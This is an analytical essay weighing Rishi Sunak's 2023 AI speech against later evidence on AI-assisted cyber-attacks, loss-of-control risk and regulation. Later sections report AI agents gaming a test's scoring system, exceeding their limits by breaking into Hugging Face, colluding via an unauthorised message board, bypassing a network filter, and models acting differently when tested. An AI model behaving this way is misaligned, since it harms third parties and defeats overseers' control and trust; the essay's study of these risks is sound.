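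This progress does not extend to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because a user can remove the refusals or switch off the filters. In 2023 officials thought it "highly unlikely" that such models would overtake the best commercial ones by 2025. They were right, but the institute estimates that open-weight models are only four to eight months behind. Strong safeguards on a company's newest model therefore delay misuse only until open-weight models catch up.

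### Fraud, phishing and malware

Officials expected AI to improve cyber-criminals' existing methods more than to create new ones. The clearest case is phishing, in which an attacker poses as someone the victim trusts in order to get a password or persuade the victim to open a harmful file. A model can collect information about the target, write a fluent personal message and imitate a familiar voice, all for many targets at once. Most attackers get into an organisation by deceiving someone who works there, so even a small improvement in deception would affect a large share of attacks.

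The threat from malware, or harmful software, was less certain. According to the UK Government's discussion paper, people on underground forums claimed to be using ChatGPT to rewrite malware in other programming languages, and AI had helped researchers produce viruses that change over time to avoid detection. But the paper describes the help that models gave as "limited", because they often produced false information. Its only example of a wholly new technique, malware that appears harmless until it reaches its intended target, comes from a 2018 conference, four years before ChatGPT was released. In Annex B, officials thought criminals "less likely" to succeed by 2025 in creating novel malware than in the other uses listed.

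Three months after the speech, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber-security, published a more detailed assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The NCSC estimated how much help, or "uplift", AI would give different attackers over the next two years. On its scale, a rating of "uplift" is higher than "moderate uplift".

| Stage of an attack | Most capable states | Other states, firms that sell to them, organised crime | Novices |
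|---|---|---|---|
| Researching targets | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Phishing, other deception, passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Moving through a network once inside | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Stealing data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

AI helps novices most with attacks that depend on persuasion, but not with those that depend on skill inside a network. The NCSC also judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the number and impact of cyber-attacks. This was more definite than anything Sunak had said, and the agency openly draws on classified intelligence.

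The same month, James Babbage, the National Crime Agency's director general for threats, said that fraud and child sexual abuse were "particularly likely to be affected" (NCSC's *Global ransomware threat expected to rise with AI*). Sunak's warning about crime was therefore the mainstream view of the agencies that deal with it. It is harder to establish how far the warning came true, because victims rarely know whether a person or a program wrote the message they received, and the NCSC's assessment contains no count of AI-assisted crimes to compare later figures with.

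The evidence on disinformation, which Sunak mentioned in the same sentence, has a similar problem. Officials cited an experiment in which people correctly judged whether news articles were written by humans or by GPT-3, a model from 2020, only about 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. This shows that readers can't spot the fakes, but not whether the fakes change what people believe or how they vote. Officials also acknowledged that disinformation was already cheap to produce without AI.

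### Could AI run a whole attack?

The forecast about fully automated hacking is the easiest of the 2023 judgements to test, because it has a probability and a date. The evidence at the time supported a cautious forecast. According to the AI Security Institute, the best models in late 2023 completed less than 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks, meaning those suited to someone with under a year's experience. Two years later they completed half of them, and in 2025 a model completed an expert-level task for the first time.

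The NCSC renewed the forecast in May 2025, during this improvement. It wrote in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to 2027, which again means 25–35% on the yardstick, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The word "advanced" was new, and it made the forecast harder to disprove, because a simple attack that was fully automated would no longer contradict it.

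Four months later, in mid-September, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its own service, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the operation with "high confidence" to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic claimed that the attackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to automate 80–90% of the work, from studying the targets to preparing stolen data for removal (SecureWorld, *Anthropic*, 2025). Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) reports that the attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number.

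If Anthropic's account is right, the forecast in Annex B held, but only narrowly. People still did 10–20% of the work, and the campaign came to light after the 18 months had ended. Anthropic sells the model involved, so it had some reason to present the model as powerful and itself as vigilant, although it also had to admit that spies had used Claude against real organisations. The percentage is also hard to interpret, because people would still have made all the important decisions if their share of the work was choosing the targets and deciding when to strike.

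A test with a fixed end point avoids this difficulty. The AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from first looking around to taking over the whole network. It estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 the institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and three successes are compatible with a true rate between about 7% and 65%.

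A month later, the AI Security Institute had tested a newer version of the same Anthropic model. It finished "The Last Ones" in six attempts out of ten and a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in three out of ten. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in three attempts out of ten.

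These results exceeded part of what the NCSC had expected in January 2024. The lowest estimates in its table were for moving through a network after the first break-in, which makes up much of the 32 steps. But the agency was looking only two years ahead, and that period had ended three months before the test results came out. It had also said it was assuming no major breakthrough in AI.

According to the AI Security Institute, the simulations are easier than real attacks because nobody defends the network, the model is not penalised for setting off alarms that would alert a security team, and it starts with access to the network, so it can skip the phishing. If "fully automate computer hacking" means taking over a small, undefended network without human help, AI could do it about a year after the forecast in Annex B expired. The tests do not establish whether AI could do the same to a well-defended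 organisation. The incidents of 2026 in which AI agents under test broke into real organisations' systems are also relevant, but nobody had ordered those attacks, so they are a problem of control more than of misuse.

The period covered by the NCSC's renewed forecast has not ended, but its probability of 25–35% now looks too low. The agency set it when the best models could not finish a simulated attack of this kind, and models have since begun improving faster. The institute measures this improvement by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate would multiply the length by 2.8 and the second by almost six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted.

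The absolute figures are less dramatic than the growth. When every model had the same limit on computing effort, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably do tasks that take an expert only 16 minutes. The estimates for the newest models are shaky because those models solved nearly everything in the test, which contains just six tasks of eight hours or more. But METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software work in general, has results that imply a doubling every 4.2 months, so the pace is probably not specific to one set of tasks.

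### Attack and defence

Sunak mentioned only the attackers, but better hacking tools also help the people who protect computers, since a program that finds a weakness can be used to repair it. The UK Government therefore declined in the discussion paper to predict whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It suggested that defence might lag in the short term, because AI might have to become much more capable than it was in 2023 to detect and repair flaws effectively.

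Later assessments suggest that AI's effect on cyber-security will differ between organisations. The NCSC wrote in 2025 that the time between the announcement of a flaw and the first attacks on it had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further. An organisation that installs fixes within hours can cope with that, but a hospital or council with old systems may not. The agency thought it almost certain that a divide would open between systems that keep pace and a large number that don't. It saw only a remote chance, 5% at most, that everyone would have AI for defence by 2027.

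So far the worst has not happened. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview dangerous enough to launch an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics replied that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests and that no catastrophe followed its release. They have a point, because a model that can take over a simulated network has evidently not made real networks impossible to defend overnight. But attackers need time to adopt a tool, and victims of skilled spying often take months to discover it. The 2025 espionage campaign became public only because the company whose model the attackers were using happened to catch them.

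## The warning about losing control of AI

Sunak gave only one sentence to his gravest warning, that superintelligence might "in the most unlikely but extreme cases" make humanity lose control of AI "completely", but it drew disproportionate attention. In *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (2023), a Spectator article, Heale thought the nickname "Dr Doom" suited him at certain points. LBC's *Rishi Sunak warns AI safety should be world priority* (2023) attributed to him the view that the risk of extinction from AI belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. He was quoting other people, though he clearly approved of what they said.

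Losing control means people can no longer direct, correct or switch off important AI systems. Sunak's word "completely" makes the claim much stronger, because it rules out recovery. A company that loses track of an AI system for a week and then shuts it down has lost control, but not completely.

### Where the claim came from

Just before his list of dangers, Sunak mentioned that the papers published that day included an intelligence assessment and called them "a stark warning". British intelligence had published nothing that expressed worry about losing control of AI, though a listener could easily have concluded that it was worried. Annex B, the paper that draws on intelligence, covers only the period to 2025 and does not assess loss of control. It comes closest where it predicts unanticipated risks from AI's "lack of predictability".

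The claim therefore rests on the discussion paper, Annex A and the Statement on AI Risk, the one-sentence warning that Sunak quoted.

Sunak's phrase "most unlikely" was a fair summary of the two papers. Officials wrote in the discussion paper that many experts thought the likelihood very low, and in the summary of Annex A that many saw an existential threat as "highly unlikely". On the probability yardstick in Annex B, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, which would be a very high probability for the end of humanity. Officials probably meant the words in their everyday sense, since they wrote "very low likelihood" later in Annex A. Neither paper gives the government's own estimate of the probability.

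Sunak tied the loss of control to superintelligence, while his officials also described ways it could happen without superintelligence. In their discussion paper's chapter on loss of control, the word "superintelligence" appears only in a footnote, in the title of a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### The Statement on AI Risk

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the Statement on 30 May 2023. The 22-word Statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority. Sunak shared it on Twitter at the time and wrote that the government was looking at it "very carefully".

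Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are the first signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, followed by the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. More than 100 professors of AI signed, as did Bill Gates, leading Chinese researchers such as Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Angela Kane, a former UN head of disarmament. Executives from Microsoft and Google signed but Meta's did not, according to *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, a post announcing the statement.

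The organisers kept the Statement short to make it easier for experts to admit to the worry, and to let them see how many others shared it. But it leaves out how likely extinction is, when and how it might happen, and how to prevent it. One signatory might put the risk at 1% and another at 50%. The Statement doesn't mention control, so some might have been thinking of a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus. Sunak introduced the quotation with "indeed", as if it confirmed what he had just said about superintelligence. The Statement is good evidence that many well-informed people thought extinction worth working to prevent, but it gives little support to any particular account of how extinction would happen.

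Some people suspected the companies' motives. The Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy. In a published reply to the Statement, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) argued that the executives who signed it were best placed to use AI to gather wealth and power, and that the rules these executives had proposed would strengthen their position.

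Sunak's own officials gave this suspicion some support. In Annex A, the UK Government said that AI companies need to make their models look powerful to attract investors, and need users, whose data help to improve the models. Officials thought it "highly likely" that these incentives influenced claims people in the industry made, in private and in public, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals people at most mental tasks, would arrive soon. The experts they consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, or said never, and several at the leading laboratories expected some form of AGI within five to ten years. The same caution applies to warnings about extinction.

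A commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, but in 2023 hardly anyone outside the companies could examine the models closely enough to do so. A commercial interest doesn't show that the claim is false, and it can't explain why so many professors signed. Companies can also have an interest in playing down danger. Meta, for example, was releasing its models for anyone to download, which strict safety rules would have threatened.

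A better criticism of Sunak's evidence is that he counted some of it twice. Officials wrote in the discussion paper that many experts feared a permanent and catastrophic loss of control, and in a footnote they cited the Statement and other warnings by Hinton and Bengio. Hinton, Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh of the University of Edinburgh all signed the Statement and contributed to Annex A. Sunak presented the papers and the Statement as if they supported each other, even though they came partly from the same people.

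Officials heard from both sides. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote the reply to the Statement, sat on the discussion paper's review panel with Bengio. Researchers at Bengio's own institute, Mila in Montreal, were also divided. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, co-written by Lajoie and Sridhar, both core members of Mila, criticised the focus on a rogue superintelligence.

### How people could lose control

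In the discussion paper, the UK Government described two ways people could lose control of AI. People might hand over decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back, or AI systems might seek influence at people's expense. Each makes the other easier, because an AI system that already runs important services has less control left to gain.

People could hand control to AI even if no AI is hostile. A business gives AI a job because AI is cheaper or better at it than a person, and its competitors have to follow. People also trust the technology more than they should. Officials cited a survey by the accountancy firm Deloitte in which 43% of those who had used generative AI wrongly believed that its answers were always correct. As the economy comes to depend on these systems, going back to human control costs more. The systems may also have changed their surroundings in ways that nobody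 understands, which would make removing them dangerous. Officials compared this to climate change, which many people can see happening and still find hard to stop.

Their evidence for the handover covered only its beginning. They pointed to recommendation algorithms that lead people to more extremist content, and to medical software that misdiagnosed patients or suggested the wrong prescriptions. They called such systems "misaligned", meaning that they pursue goals their makers didn't intend. But a wrong prescription may just be a mistake rather than misalignment, and a hospital can go back to asking a doctor. The examples show that organisations keep using flawed software, but not that an organisation could become unable to stop.

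For an AI system to take control from people, officials wrote, it needs both the disposition to do so and the capability to succeed against countermeasures. The probability is therefore a product:

P(AI takes control) = P(disposition) × P(capability, given disposition)

If each factor were one in ten, the overall risk would be one in a hundred. Officials didn't estimate either factor, but because the two are multiplied, someone can take each half of the argument seriously and still think the outcome very unlikely.

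The disposition could come from a person. A terrorist might instruct an AI system to preserve itself at any cost, and officials noted that some people regard advanced AI as humanity's natural successor. It could also arise by accident, and the argument for that has four steps:

1. Developers can't write a complex goal directly into code. They train the system on data about what people prefer, and it learns an approximation.
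2. The approximation can be wrong. In a 2017 experiment, researchers used human feedback to train an AI system to grasp a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the ball.
3. Many goals are easier to achieve if people have less control. A system that people have switched off can't achieve anything.
4. A system that consistently acts to advance its goals might therefore resist human control without anyone having told it to.

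The first two steps had good experimental support in 2023. People disagree about the fourth. The claw fooled the camera because the human judges rewarded it for doing so, and it had no plans beyond the task. It was largely conjecture whether a more capable system would have goals lasting and ambitious enough to make it resist people. Officials reported that some researchers doubted anyone could judge such scenarios, while others thought AI development was heading towards them by default.

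The evidence on capability was thinner. In an online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one opinion, and afterwards they were considerably more likely to hold that opinion. Other researchers had found that larger models lied more persuasively in simple games. Both findings concern manipulation, which officials considered one of the most immediate dangers because AI was still confined almost entirely to computers. But influencing a writer's opinion takes far less capability than defeating a government that is trying to switch the AI off. Officials accepted this, and wrote that the capabilities of the time were "not sufficient to pose significant risks".

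### "Insufficient evidence to rule out"

In Annex A, the Government Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned or inadequately controlled.

Taken alone, this finding is very weak, because there is insufficient evidence to rule out all sorts of disasters, most of which will never happen. The reason for the lack of evidence gives it some force. Developers couldn't fully explain how their models worked or predict what the next ones would be able to do, and there were no agreed tests for the most dangerous abilities. If an engineer can't rule out that a bridge will collapse because nobody has inspected it, it is sensible to inspect that bridge but premature to close every bridge in the country.

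The office also said that several things would have to go wrong. An AI system would have to gain or be given control of something like weapons or financial systems. It would then have to use those systems while defeating every attempt to stop it or switch it off. The damage could be indirect, for example if its actions led to a war.

Annex A includes one danger that fits neither of the discussion paper's routes. Fierce competition might put one company so far ahead that many essential services depended on its model, and a single fault could then bring them all down. This could happen even if no AI system sought power or was especially intelligent. Of the dangers in Annex A, it is the most ordinary, the furthest from what Sunak described, and probably the easiest to reduce, since governments already know how to require back-up systems.

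Experts told the office about five abilities that would make an existential threat more likely:

- acting autonomously;
- evading shutdown or oversight, for instance by copying itself to another computer;
- cooperating with other highly capable AI systems;
- recognising its situation, and so perhaps behaving differently in training than in real use;
- improving itself.

They broadly agreed on the list, but not on whether these abilities would appear only if somebody designed them or could emerge unplanned as models grew. This affects what a law could achieve. Parliament can ban companies from building self-copying programs, but the ban would be less effective if a company could build one without knowing it.

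### From a small chance to a duty to act

Sunak's officials put his case for acting on an unlikely danger more strongly than he did. They wrote in the discussion paper's conclusion: "Regardless of likelihood, these risks require further research." Taken literally, that can't be right, because nobody should pay for research into a danger with no chance of happening. Likelihood always matters, but how much depends on what the proposed action costs.

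An action is worth its cost if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, r is the share of the risk that the action removes, L is the loss and C is the cost. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a government will spend £2 million to save one life. The £100 million that Sunak quoted for the taskforce then has to save 50 lives on average. If the disaster would kill all 67 million people in Britain, p × r has to exceed about one in 1.3 million. A taskforce that removed only 1% of the risk would still be worth the money if the risk were above roughly one in 13,000.

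A halt to AI development that cost the country £100 billion would have to save 50,000 lives on average to be justified. Even if the halt removed half the risk, the risk would have to be above about one in 670. A small probability can therefore justify a cheap measure without justifying an expensive one. Sunak's reasoning is sound for research and testing, which is mostly what he used it for, but it would have been far from sufficient as an argument for stopping AI.

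Nobody knows the probability of losing control of AI. Precaution might also have disastrous consequences, such as driving the research to a country that takes less care, and nobody can estimate their probability either. Multiplying these guesses by the harm at stake therefore can't settle whether precaution is the better choice.

Lazar and colleagues objected, more practically, that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They asked whether the signatories believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the signatories instead thought the danger depended on a further scientific advance that nobody could foresee, as Lazar and colleagues suspected, the harms AI was already causing should come first. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) repeats the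 point about urgency and adds that researchers' resources are limited.

The demand to shut down the data centres does not account for competition between companies. If one company shuts down alone, its rivals will continue the work, a problem officials had described in the discussion paper. This argument is also a convenient excuse, so anyone who relies on it should support rules that bind every company equally.

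The argument about urgency is stronger, but it leaves out how long preparation takes. If reliable safety tests take ten years to develop and the danger might come in ten years, then work on the tests is urgent now. Lazar and colleagues wanted governments to apply the precautionary principle and take steps against risks that had not yet appeared. They disagreed with the signatories more about how high to rank extinction than about whether to prepare for it. Their objection therefore counts against calling the risk a "global priority", a phrase Sunak borrowed, but it counts little against his own weaker claim that leaders should take the risk seriously and act.

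Officials took a similar position in Annex A. They wrote that work on today's risks would also be good preparation for some future ones, and that neglecting clear near-term risks for unpredictable ones "would be inefficient".

The probability of losing control of AI remains unknown. The best response is to learn more while doing so takes few resources, and this is the strongest case for what Sunak did. His warning should also be reassessed as evidence comes in.

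### What AI agents have done since

In 2023 officials wrote that no AI system could copy itself and survive on the internet on its own, although researchers at ARC Evals (now METR) had found that agents could do some of the necessary tasks. The AI Security Institute has since tested models on simplified versions of the steps, such as obtaining computing power. By late 2025 it had found that models were much better at these steps than those of 2023, but still unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions. The institute asked the models to try, so the tests don't show whether a model would do it unasked.

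The International AI Safety Report is a scientific review chaired by Bengio and supported by more than 30 countries. Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, an account of the 2026 edition, begins with deepfakes, biological weapons and cyber-attacks, which are mainly risks of misuse. Bengio and his colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously. They also found that models had become more likely to notice when they were being tested. Annex A had listed that ability, which makes good test results less reassuring because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it.

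They published this in February 2026. From 11 to 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told them to attack it. METR investigated and reported that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

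This supports the accidental version of the argument about disposition. OpenAI wanted to measure the agents' skill, but the agents targeted the scoring system instead, much as the claw had fooled the camera nine years earlier. This time the agents worked together, to another company's detriment. But OpenAI had assigned them hacking tasks, so people had supplied part of the disposition. An interest in how a test is scored is also much narrower than a desire to be free of human control.

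The agents' capability was more alarming. They got through a real company's defences. OpenAI didn't establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, and then moved to contain them. So for about a week, a leading developer didn't realise it had lost control of some of its agents. That is far short of humanity losing control "completely", but it is more than officials thought AI capable of in 2023.

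The break-in at Hugging Face gives anyone who believed that AI systems would never pursue dangerous aims nobody gave them reason to reconsider. It challenges people less if they thought a catastrophe was unlikely because somebody would notice and intervene, since somebody did. It also fits a prediction by Lazar and colleagues that people using AI would cause any given harm well before a rogue AI did. The Chinese spying campaign that Anthropic reported, in which people directed the attack, came ten months before the break-in.

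Other incidents followed. At the end of July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests, which points to human carelessness at least as much as to the models' aims. In September an OpenAI agent got around a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and much other work with its most capable models, and reportedly shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its limits. Both decisions were expensive for a company racing its rivals, so competition had not yet made it impossible to stop.

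## The argument against rushing to regulate

Sunak told the Royal Society that only nation states had "the power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe from AI. He then declined to use the most obvious of those powers, which is to make law. Sunak gave his reasons in a few sentences, which amount to an argument with four premises and two conclusions (steps 4 and 6):

1. Innovation is good for Britain, so the government should encourage it unless it has a strong reason not to.
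2. A law makes sense only if the people who write it understand its subject.
3. Nobody yet fully understands advanced AI.
4. So Parliament should not rush to regulate it.
5. The government can come to understand AI models by examining them.
6. So it should build the capacity to do that first.

Sunak linked the presumption for innovation to the point about not yet understanding AI with the words "in any case", which implies that either is enough reason not to rush. Someone who cares little about start-ups could still agree that it's foolish to write laws for something officials don't understand. But that reason applies only until officials have learned enough, whereas Sunak said the government would "always" presume in favour of innovation. He didn't say what would justify overriding that presumption.

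The word "rush" makes his conclusion hard to dispute, since almost nobody wants hurried laws. Most of his critics only wanted him to start.

### The presumption in favour of innovation

Under Sunak's presumption against rushing to regulate, anyone who wants a law on AI has to show that Britain needs it, while a company that wants to release a model has nothing to prove. That is a sensible default for most products, because they can't do much harm before somebody notices. It is harder to defend for AI, which Sunak himself said might help someone build a biological weapon.

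Taking questions after the speech, Sunak credited Britain's "principles-based, proportionate" rules with its success in technology, life sciences and financial services, according to City AM's *Rishi Sunak*. Life sciences and finance are odd examples, because both do well even though no company can sell a new medicine in Britain without a regulator's approval and no bank can take deposits without authorisation. Sunak could have replied that regulators developed those rules over decades of experience, which nobody had with AI, but that would repeat his point about not yet understanding AI rather than give the presumption separate support.

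Later figures give some idea of how much regulation holds back new AI models. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, which has a far-reaching AI law. Smith treats the delays as an argument against regulation. But Britain had no law on frontier AI, so something else must have caused its 7%. The EU missed or waited for four more releases in every hundred than Britain did. That would matter if one of the four were the best tool for repairing software, but it isn't evidence that regulation stifles an industry.

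### Laws for things nobody fully understands

The claim that lawmakers must understand a technology before they regulate it is false if taken literally. Pharmacologists still debate how paracetamol relieves pain, but regulators allow its sale because they know what it does to patients. Medicines law requires evidence of results, which a company can supply without fully explaining how the drug works.

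Sunak's point is much better against some kinds of law than others:

| Possible rule | What lawmakers need to know first | Force of Sunak's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Ban any model that fails a safety test | Which tests predict real harm | Strong |
| License the training of powerful models | Which models are dangerous enough | Fairly strong |
| Make developers report serious incidents | What counts as serious | Weak |
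| Make developers open their models to public testers | Who the leading developers are | Weak |

A badly designed safety test could keep a harmless model off the market or let a dangerous one pass, and in 2023 nobody had tests good enough for Parliament to write into law. Sunak said the government was building expertise "instead" of regulating, but it could have done both. A law requiring companies to report incidents or give testers access to their models would have helped the government's testers and produced the knowledge he wanted.

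The strongest evidence for Sunak's argument came from the European Union. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before the release of ChatGPT. The draft classified AI mostly by use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and had few provisions for models with many uses. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, which were still going on when Sunak spoke. Because they fixed the draft before it became law, the episode supports drafting flexible legislation more than it supports drafting none.

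A US order issued four days after the speech counts against Sunak's argument, because officials didn't have to understand AI models to ask about them. On 30 October 2023 President Biden required companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. The order set no safety standard, and its threshold was crude because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which is a reason to put the reporting duty into a statute.

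Waiting also has a drawback that Sunak left out. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, pointed out in 1980 that while a technology is young, nobody knows what controls it needs, and by the time they do, so many people depend on it that it is hard to change. Parliament can reduce the risk of acting early by leaving technical thresholds to regulations that ministers can update, or by giving a law an expiry date.

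### "Down the line"

According to City AM, when reporters pressed Sunak on regulation after the speech, he said the government should "first build the understanding" and turn to practical measures "down the line", once it knew "exactly" what it faced. So he did not rule out regulation permanently. But no government knows exactly what it faces in any field, and a minister who wanted to delay a law could use that standard to do so indefinitely.

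He also said that once the government understood the risks, "if they manifest themselves", it would be far better placed to choose a response. That is sensible for fraud, because officials can watch the early cases and adjust, but it is a poor rule for a disaster. A few minutes earlier, Sunak had called for action on unlikely risks because their consequences would be so serious. A government can wait for evidence from tests and still act in time, but if it waits for the harm itself, it may be too late.

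Sunak ruled out a temporary ban on developing human-level AI, or AGI, because he did not think it would be "practical or enforceable". People were discussing the idea because thousands, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, had signed an open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4.

Sunak had good reason to doubt that the ban was practical. AGI did not exist, and researchers had no agreed test for it, so the ban would have had to limit something measurable, such as the computing power used in training. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer calculations, so regulators would have had to keep lowering the limit.

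Whether a ban could be enforced depends on who imposes it. Britain alone could only have driven the work abroad. The United States and China together would have had a better chance, because training a frontier model took thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, which are relatively easy to find. Sunak was about to host both countries at Bletchley and could at least have raised the question. He was right that he could not impose an enforceable ban in October 2023, but that is not a reason to reject milder rules. A country can require any company that sells to its citizens to report incidents, wherever the company trains its models.

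### Who marks the homework

Sunak's refusal to legislate came moments after he had said that the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework". Associated Press' *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* (2023) put the two remarks close together, with a "however" between them. The two positions are compatible because a government can examine models without a law if the companies agree, and the leading ones had promised access that summer. But without a law, a company could refuse, send a model too late for proper testing, or release it whatever the testers found.

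The best defence of relying on companies' consent is that it was quick. A bill typically takes a year or more to draft and pass, and civil servants may learn less from engineers who are legally compelled to help than from those who want to. Companies also have reason to cooperate, since refusing would look bad and might provoke the law they hope to avoid. The threat of a law made Sunak's voluntary system credible, but it works only if companies believe a law is possible. Sunak weakened that threat by announcing that his government would "always" lean towards innovation.

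A week later, at the end of the Bletchley summit, Sunak said that a new agreement on testing meant the public would no longer have to rely on companies to mark their own homework. LBC's *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says* (2023) noted that the agreement was voluntary. Three years later, the government had a role in checking models, but Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* reported that MPs who took evidence from developers heard that each company still set its own safety threshold and judged whether its models met it.

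### Objections that week

Peter Kyle, then Labour's shadow science and technology secretary, told City AM on the day of the speech that Sunak should "back up his words with action". He complained that the government had yet to publish concrete proposals for regulating the most powerful models.

Sunak could fairly have answered that an institute and a summit were concrete measures, and that detailed rules would be guesswork until the institute had done some testing. That answers a demand for immediate legislation, but Kyle, who had no details of his own that day, had asked for the "next steps". A government can publish those before it knows the details. Sunak could have said which findings would lead him to legislate, or promised a decision within a year.

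Other critics wanted laws about how people use AI. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* quotes Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, who called for new employment legislation and warned that the labour market could become "a wild west". Experts in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* thought Sunak was still focused too much on speculative catastrophes and too little on harms AI was already causing.

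The government argued that existing regulators could handle these uses under the five principles in its March 2023 white paper. That answer is reasonable where a regulator already has the power to act, but weaker for a worker who wants to challenge a decision made by software, because the principles had no legal force. Sunak's argument that AI was not yet understood well enough to regulate is also least convincing here, because rules about how employers use current models don't depend on knowing what future models might do.

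ITPro's claim that Sunak was defying businesses is less persuasive. Its evidence includes a survey in which 99% of European business and IT professionals worried about attackers exploiting AI, and another in which 59% of senior executives were seriously concerned about the risks of adopting it. People can have these worries without wanting Parliament to regulate developers. Some in the industry agreed with Sunak, including Amanda Brock, head of OpenUK, which represents open technology. She said he was right not to rush and hoped Britain would avoid Europe's mistakes, though she too wanted "principles-based regulation" eventually.

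ITPro made the better point that in its white paper the government had ruled out a statutory approach only "initially". The government expected to give regulators a legal duty to have regard to the five principles "when parliamentary time allows". Sunak did not mention that duty, so his speech was vaguer on this point than his government's published policy.

### From "not to rush" to "likely be necessary"

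Sunak shifted his position within a week of the speech. At his closing press conference at Bletchley on 2 November 2023, a reporter asked whether a non-binding deal with the companies was enough. He replied that "ultimately, binding requirements will likely be necessary", but that they should be based on evidence from the new institute's tests (LBC's *Rishi Sunak announces agreement with tech firms to vet AI models* (2023)).

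This was a better position than the one in the speech, because it treated the question as when to regulate and proposed waiting for test results rather than for risks to "manifest themselves". Sunak also gave a new reason for delay, that legislation "takes time and we need to move faster". That is a reason to make a voluntary deal first, but not to put off the bill, because the longer a law takes to write, the sooner a government has to start.

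His government set out the position more fully in February 2024, in its response to the white paper consultation. It accepted that every country would eventually have to legislate on AI, once the risks were better understood. It also made an early case for binding requirements on the few companies developing the most capable general-purpose models, to be used if voluntary measures and existing powers proved inadequate. This was close to the list of "next steps" that Kyle had asked for. But the government gave no date and would decide for itself whether the voluntary measures had failed, and it lost the general election five months later.

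Labour had promised to regulate sooner. LBC's *Labour vows to force firms developing powerful AI to meet requirements* (2023) reported that on the last day of the Bletchley summit, the party said it would "urgently" introduce binding rules. Companies would have to tell the government before they trained a model above a certain capability level, and carry out safety tests under independent oversight. Kyle called Sunak an "inaction man" who had warned of risks that "could end our way of life" and then done nothing about them.

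Labour's plan had a flaw that supports Sunak's caution. Nobody can measure the capability of a model that doesn't exist yet, and the government had just explained in its own papers how badly developers predicted what their next model could do. A duty to report before training therefore needs a substitute for capability, such as computing power. The flaw shows how easily a politician can promise a rule that nobody could apply as written, although lawyers and engineers could have fixed it in drafting, as Biden's officials had that week.

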